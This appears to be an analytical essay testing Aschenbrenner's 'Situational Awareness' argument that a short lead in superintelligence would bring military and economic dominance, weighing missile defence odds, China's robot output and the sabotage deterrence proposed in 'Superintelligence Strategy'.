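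The Gulf War shows how much false targets can matter in missile defense. American forces used the Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the US Army and the manufacturers reported superb results. Later analyses put its success rate as low as 9% and found that 45% of the 158 Patriots had been fired at debris or false targets. Modern interceptors are much better, but a missile designed to deceive them is far harder to intercept than one that breaks up on its way down.

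The other weak assumption is that interceptors fail independently. If one misses because of a software flaw or an unfamiliar decoy, the next 15 will probably miss for the same reason, so extra interceptors help only with random failures. A superintelligence might find these shared weaknesses in simulation, but it could not be sure it had found them all without testing the defence against the rival's actual missiles.

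Aschenbrenner supports his optimism with Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 drones and missiles. However, more than half were slow drones, and a 99% success rate is much less reassuring against nuclear weapons. If a defence stopped 99% of 500 nuclear missiles, five would still get through, possibly with several warheads each.

### Whether a nuclear deterrent could fail

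Nuclear deterrence relies on a second strike. A country hit by a surprise attack must have enough weapons left to destroy cities in return, so that an enemy has no reason to attack first. Countries protect these weapons by hiding them in submarines and moving them on trucks.

Aschenbrenner thinks it likely that superintelligence could defeat such a deterrent. He suggests several methods, which the leader could combine:

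- Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers.
- Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces.
- A much better missile defence could stop whatever the rival managed to launch.
- Entirely new technology might disable nuclear weapons from a distance.

Only the drones and the missile defence would need mass production. The sensors might require a few satellites and underwater devices, along with software to analyse their data, so the claim about sensors could hold even if robotics failed.

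The difficulty is that the attack has to succeed almost completely at the first attempt. Suppose that a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all ten is only 60%:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

With a 99% chance for each submarine, the attacker would still miss at least one about 10% of the time. This calculation again assumes independence, which may be unfair to Aschenbrenner, because a sensor that can find one quiet submarine might find the others too. But a single unexpected problem could also hide all of them, and the attacker would discover it only during the war.

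Combining the methods improves the odds. If the attacker destroyed 95% of a rival's 500 missiles before launch, 25 would remain. A missile defence that stopped 99% of those would let at least one through about 22% of the time:

1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.22

This result is far better than either method could achieve alone, so Aschenbrenner's claim deserves to be taken seriously. But few governments would start a war with a one-in-five chance of losing a city. For the war to be "no contest", as he puts it, the leader would need to be almost certain that several untested systems would all work.

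The leading country might not have to attack, however. A rival that believed its own weapons would fail might give way in a crisis. But neither side could be sure the weapons would fail, and a government whose deterrent seemed useless could still threaten to use it.

In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) cites Aschenbrenner and argues that AGI would be a greater strategic threat than nuclear weapons. He thinks countries without AGI would have no defence against an enemy that used it. He imagines American AGI developing a defence by 2030 that makes incoming nuclear weapons harmless.

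Zweibelson describes a scenario without analysing how such a defence would work, so he adds little evidence that one is possible. In the scenario, China has its own AGI by the time the American system takes control of national defence, and the two systems then fight and destroy almost all advanced technology in both countries. So even in an account that accepts most of Aschenbrenner's assumptions about AI, a rival that is only slightly behind can still do unacceptable damage.

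Others worry about how governments would behave if they believed the claim. *The AI guys meet national security*, a critical blog post from 2024, observes that a country immune to nuclear attack would seem free to strike first. Aschenbrenner also expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous" at the beginning, and wants the leading country to offer its rivals a settlement instead.

### What the weaker side could do

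The nuclear claim is weakest if the rival has time to respond, for a reason Aschenbrenner gives in a footnote on arms control. He writes that the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals during the 1980s but kept thousands of weapons, so neither could escape destruction by secretly building more. The same reasoning applies to defence, because a rival that feared losing its deterrent could build more missiles, and the leading country would have to build as many as 1,000 more interceptors for each one.

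It could also take cheaper measures, such as adding decoys, spreading its launchers over more places, or building dummy launchers to confuse the sensors. It could also prepare to launch its missiles as soon as it detected an attack, or authorise local commanders to fire if they lost contact with the capital. These last two measures would make a surprise attack much less attractive but would also make accidental nuclear war more likely.

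New technology could help the weaker side too. Aschenbrenner expects weapons of mass destruction to keep getting cheaper, and he suggests that future nuclear weapons might be far more numerous and reach their targets undetected. If so, a country could threaten terrible damage without matching the leader's factories. This is hard to reconcile with his prediction of "impenetrable" missile defence. But he also expects rapid progress to upset deterrence repeatedly, so an advantage in defence might last only until a rival found a way around it.

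How much a weaker rival could do depends on the length of the leader's lead and on whether the rival tried to stop the AI programme before it succeeded. Hacking or a secret advance in sensors might give almost no warning. An interceptor programme that needed nine or ten doublings would be visible for years in satellite images of new factories, test launches and missile sites, so a nuclear power could start adding decoys long before the interceptors were ready.

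## Economic dominance and the contest with China

Aschenbrenner predicts that within a decade at most, "the GDP of those with the lead would trounce those behind". He would be right if everyone else kept growing at ordinary rates. But if an equally large rival began the same rapid growth two years later, even growth of 30% a year would leave the leader's economy only about 1.6 times as large after ten years. China, the rival he has in mind, installs nine times as many factory robots as the United States, so an American lead in AI might not lead to one in production.

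### How large the gap would become

Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One grows 2% a year, and robots allow the other to grow much faster. After ten years, the leader's size relative to the other country is:

(1 + leader's growth rate)¹⁰ ÷ 1.02¹⁰

Now suppose the second country starts the same rapid growth two years late. Both then grow equally fast for the last eight years, so only the first two years make a difference:

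(1 + leader's growth rate)² ÷ 1.02²

| Leader's growth rate | Leader's relative size if the rival stays at 2% | If the rival starts two years late |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 20% | 5.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 30% | 11.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 100% (doubling every year) | 840 times | 3.8 times |

A 1.6-fold advantage is too small to count as dominance, since it is roughly the gap between the American and Chinese economies today at market exchange rates. The ratio stops rising once both countries grow at the same rate. To become ten times as large as a rival following the same growth path later, the leader would need a head start of nine and a half years at 30% annual growth, or about three and a half years if output doubled every year.

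Growth might also accelerate as an automated economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) with a formula in which Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time in years and k is a constant:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Suppose the follower starts with an output of 1, the leader with 1.6, and k is 0.1. The follower initially grows 10% a year and the leader 16%.

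| Year | Follower's output | Leader's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 40 | 16 |

The leader's output becomes infinite a few months later, so no real economy could follow this path for long. But if growth accelerated like this for even a few years, a two-year head start could be enough for Aschenbrenner's prediction to come true. The formula leaves out that the countries could trade and copy technology, both of which would help the follower.

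### A lead of months and a delay of years

*Situational Awareness* also suggests that a lead of "mere months" in superintelligence could be decisive, although Aschenbrenner allows a few years before robots can build factories. If the leader were six months ahead and robots took one to three years, the rival would have its own superintelligence before the leader had its first robot-built factory.

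The claim about months relies on hacking, small drone swarms and biological weapons, so there is no contradiction. The industrial explosion therefore plays no part in his fastest scenario. Robot factories could matter only if the lead lasted for years, or if the leader used its first months to stop the rival from catching up.

An AI lead also becomes a factory lead only if the leader can build robots about as quickly as its rival:

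factory lead = AI lead + rival's robot delay − leader's robot delay

The table shows the results if the leader needs three years after reaching superintelligence.

| AI lead | Rival also needs three years | Rival needs two years | Rival needs one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Leader 6 months ahead | Rival 6 months ahead | Rival 18 months ahead |
| 1 year | Leader 1 year ahead | Level | Rival 1 year ahead |
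| 2 years | Leader 2 years ahead | Leader 1 year ahead | Level |
| 3 years | Leader 3 years ahead | Leader 2 years ahead | Leader 1 year ahead |

Even if a lead in AI carries over in full to robot factories, the resulting advantage may be small. If the number of factories doubled every year, a six-month lead would give the leader only 41% more of them. The leader might use its AI to get robots sooner, though mainly by shortening the time spent on research.

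Aschenbrenner calls a two-year AI lead "healthy". In a footnote he notes that the Chinese model Yi-Large reached GPT-4's level more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4, so the lead in 2024 was probably shorter than he wanted. He also thinks China could eliminate the lead by stealing the laboratories' algorithms or trained models.

A commenter in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a discussion of Davidson's article on LessWrong, expects secrets to become easier to keep because once AI systems do the research, few people will know anything worth stealing, and a rival can't plant a human spy among the AI systems. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. Both conditions are demanding, especially for a small nation that has to import ore and machine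 tools.

### China's strength in manufacturing

Aschenbrenner himself gives the best reason to doubt that America would stay ahead in production. He writes that if China can do one thing better than the United States, "it's building stuff". In the decade before the essay, China added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity barely grew. He expects electricity and construction to limit the largest AI data centres more than chips do, and concludes that China could outbuild the United States in such data centres.

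Aschenbrenner doesn't apply the same reasoning to robot factories, though they too would need power, construction and many manufactured parts. The chapter therefore gives a reason to think America could reach superintelligence first and still fall behind in robots.

The figures for industrial robots, which are mostly arms, show how large China's advantage is. They come from *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, which the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, published in September 2026.

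| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | Almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | Fewer than 25,000 | −8% |
| World | More than 600,000 | +11% |

China's share of the world total was 59%, up from 54% in 2024. Its advantage over the United States can be expressed in doublings:

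log₂(354,000 ÷ 38,500) ≈ 3.2 doublings

If installations doubled every year in both countries, the United States would need a head start of more than three years to match China. The four other countries in the table together installed almost 130,000 robots, which reduces the gap to about 1.4 doublings. An American-led alliance that shared its technology and factories would therefore have a much better chance than the United States alone.

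China's lead partly reflects the size of its workforce. IFR counts 166 robots per 10,000 workers in China, fewer than in the United States and far fewer than Germany's 449 or South Korea's 1,220. Foreign suppliers also provided 45% of the robots China installed in 2025. But China can expand quickly. Its stock of industrial robots doubled from one million to two million between 2021 and 2024, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). IFR expects the Chinese market to grow only 5% to 10% a year through 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), so IFR isn't forecasting an industrial explosion.

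### Humanoids and their parts

China's share of humanoid production is even larger. *Embodied AI* (2026), a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, puts Chinese output at 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90% of the world total. Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ widely. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives figures from the research firm IDC, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three other estimates. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports the highest estimate, from a Chinese industry committee.

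| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide | Not stated |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 worldwide | Not stated |
| IDC | More than 19,000 from China | 77.9% |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 from Chinese companies | Almost all |
| China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | More than 40,000 from China | 97% |

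The Chinese industry bodies give the highest figures and have an interest in doing so. Some of the disagreement about shares may also come from counting where robots are used instead of where they are made. TIME's *China dominates the physical AI race* puts China's share of humanoid installations in 2025 at just over 80%, which is lower than its share of production.

These robots are not yet replacing many workers. MERICS quotes the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese manufacturer, as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. They usually cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, and one Chinese brokerage estimates that the price would have to fall to 160,000 yuan for them to pay for themselves in two years. According to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*, China's five-year plan projects that humanoids will become commercial products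 only towards 2030.

The supply of parts matters more for a future buildout than this year's sales. MERICS reports that 63% of the key companies in the humanoid supply chain are Chinese. China's electric-car industry already makes batteries, sensors and motors that robots can use, and China dominates the rare earths needed for strong magnets. But one German and two Japanese companies make 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning, and most major Chinese robot makers depend on chips and software from the American company Nvidia. A Chinese ranking of competitiveness in key components gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C, although the United States gets the A in computing modules and robot hands.

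Each side could therefore slow the other by cutting off supplies. A superintelligence might design replacements for the missing parts, but someone would still have to build factories to make those parts, and China has more of the suppliers, engineers and workers needed to build them.

### Losing the race to AGI and winning the industrial one

Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed this possibility in January 2026, in the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* They considered whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in the industrial explosion, and whether one could lose the race to AGI but still win the race to industrial dominance.

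An autocracy may have an advantage because it can make people consume less and reinvest more. In the simple US growth example, an economy in which robots did all the work would grow 9% a year if it reinvested 35% of its output and 15% if it reinvested half. Suppose a democracy starts first and reinvests 35%, while an equally large autocracy starts two years later and reinvests half. The autocracy overtakes the democracy after about four and a half years and is a third larger after ten. The investment shares are invented, but the example shows that a two-year lead is not safe against a government willing to build much faster.

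An autocracy could also override local opposition to factories, mines and power stations. But high investment can be wasteful. MERICS describes Chinese humanoid companies as burning money in a price war, and Chinese officials are beginning to worry about such self-defeating competition. Democracies have mobilised too, as American tank production in the Second World War showed, though usually only after a war had begun.

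Davidson and MacAskill also discussed why an economy twice the size of its rival's might have a 30-year technological advantage, enough for military dominance. The figure matches the time countries have historically taken to double their output. At that rate, the 1.6-fold advantage in the earlier table would be worth about 21 years. But the conversion works only if the larger economy also has more advanced technology, because a country can double its output by building twice as many of the same factories, which would give it more weapons but not better ones.

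### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought argues that one country could become dominant without attacking anyone if its economy grew larger than all the others combined and kept widening its lead. Even if larger economies grow faster, the country would first need more than half of world output, because otherwise the smaller countries could trade with each other and grow faster as a bloc.

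The United States now has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and that a similar rise would take America to about 70%. Since eight times a quarter would be 200%, the comparison makes sense only for the ratio of American output to everyone else's:

(0.25 ÷ 0.75) × 8 ≈ 2.7, so America's share ≈ 2.7 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 73%

The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. As a bloc, they could outgrow the authoritarian countries, but members might worry about the precedent. If 51 equal members of a group of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25.

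Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that technology spreads. Followers can copy the leader's inventions, and they can buy a robot and take it apart. American AI companies would also have a strong reason to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. He imagines American superintelligence telling workers in Germany how to turn their existing plants into robot factories. The next generation of robots would then start out in Germany, even though the AI was American.

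This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's economic claim, because ordinary trade would be enough to let other countries build factories using American AI. Washington could forbid the sales, but American companies would lose a great deal of income and might lose customers to China. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading.

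He also considers whether a single company could do it. A company with $1 trillion of machines and buildings would have to overtake about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its AI monopoly lasted nine months after that, its capital would have to double every month:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

Davidson estimated one doubling a year just after AGI, and at that rate the same growth would take more than eight years. He later came to think faster doubling was more plausible if a software intelligence explosion came first. The calculation also applies to countries, because a short AI lead produces an overwhelming industrial lead only if factories multiply extremely fast.

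Space might offer another way to stay ahead, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. In a November 2026 podcast listed in Forethought's *ForeWord*, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discussed whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. They expect SpaceX to give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in regular use. But rivals could jam or hack satellites and attack launch sites, and an industry in space would have to start with machines made on Earth.

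### The plan for an American lead

Aschenbrenner bases his policy proposals on his view that the lead in AI will be decisive. He wants the United States to protect its laboratories from spies, build its data centres at home or in allied democracies, and involve the military and intelligence agencies in AI. He thinks a lead of about two years would also let the country pause for, say, six months during the intelligence explosion to make its systems safer, while a lead of only two months would leave it no time to spare.

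Aschenbrenner proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He compares this to the US offer of help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for commitments not to build nuclear weapons. He considers an earlier treaty between equals unrealistic because he thinks either side could win the contest by secretly breaking it.

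The deal has a similar weakness. If superintelligence makes America as dominant as Aschenbrenner expects, nothing would force America to keep its promise of non-interference. China might therefore prefer to act while it still could.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes this central to its case against trying to monopolise superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper criticises a US congressional commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, which is close to Aschenbrenner's plan.

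They argue that rivals would feel threatened whether the project succeeded or its developers lost control of the AI, so they would try to disable the project before either happened. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. A rival could begin by spying and then secretly corrupt a model's training. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, use missiles. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

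Aschenbrenner sees the same danger, and predicts in a footnote that countries will have a "big incentive" to disable enemy superintelligence before it produces a physical advantage such as missile defences or drone swarms. The time he allows for building robots makes the problem worse, because if those defences depend on robot factories, the leading country could spend one to three years with an AI that alarms its rivals and little new hardware to protect it.

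Sabotage is less certain to work than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. A rival would need to know when a project had become dangerous, and even with access inside Anthropic, METR's staff took eleven weeks to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Developers could keep copies of a damaged model elsewhere and resume training. A missile attack on American data centres would also risk nuclear war, so the United States might not believe the threat. But even partial sabotage could delay the leader by several months, enough to erase the shorter leads in Aschenbrenner's argument.

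Like Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and colleagues think a country with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the Spanish overwhelmed the Aztecs, so they expect rivals to take such risks to prevent it. They propose agreed inspections, so that countries can tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and data centres far from cities, so that any attack kills fewer people.

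A commenter in another LessWrong discussion, *A 2032 takeoff story*, thinks forecasts like Aschenbrenner's overstate America's position when it takes the lead. The commenter's reason is that powerful new weapons would cancel most of the advantage of a large industrial lead, as nuclear weapons do today.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some early readers of *Situational Awareness* feared it would help bring about the contest it describes. If American officials first learned about superintelligence as a race against China, they might treat caution as optional. Chinese officials would then see an American rush for dominance and start one of their own.

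Aschenbrenner expects China to join the race regardless of what Americans write. He thinks the Chinese government will notice AI's rapid progress and revenue growth and recognize on its own the danger of falling behind. That is plausible, but an open American bid for supremacy would still strengthen China's reasons to hurry and to refuse joint limits.

Some evidence suggests that China has had different priorities. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, a 2026 podcast about a visit to the country, includes "the race framing nobody in China used" among its topics, though a visitor's conversations reveal little about secret government plans. HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* describes research by Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen, who find that China treats AI mainly as an input to production. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) points out that rigorous research on how AGI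 would affect the rivalry is still scarce.

If Rithmire and Chen are right, the critics have a good case that America could provoke China into a race to superintelligence that it had not yet joined. But their finding is less reassuring about the industrial contest, because a country that concentrates on putting AI into factories is preparing for an industrial explosion whether or not it expects one. It could also benefit from superintelligence soon after someone else invents it.
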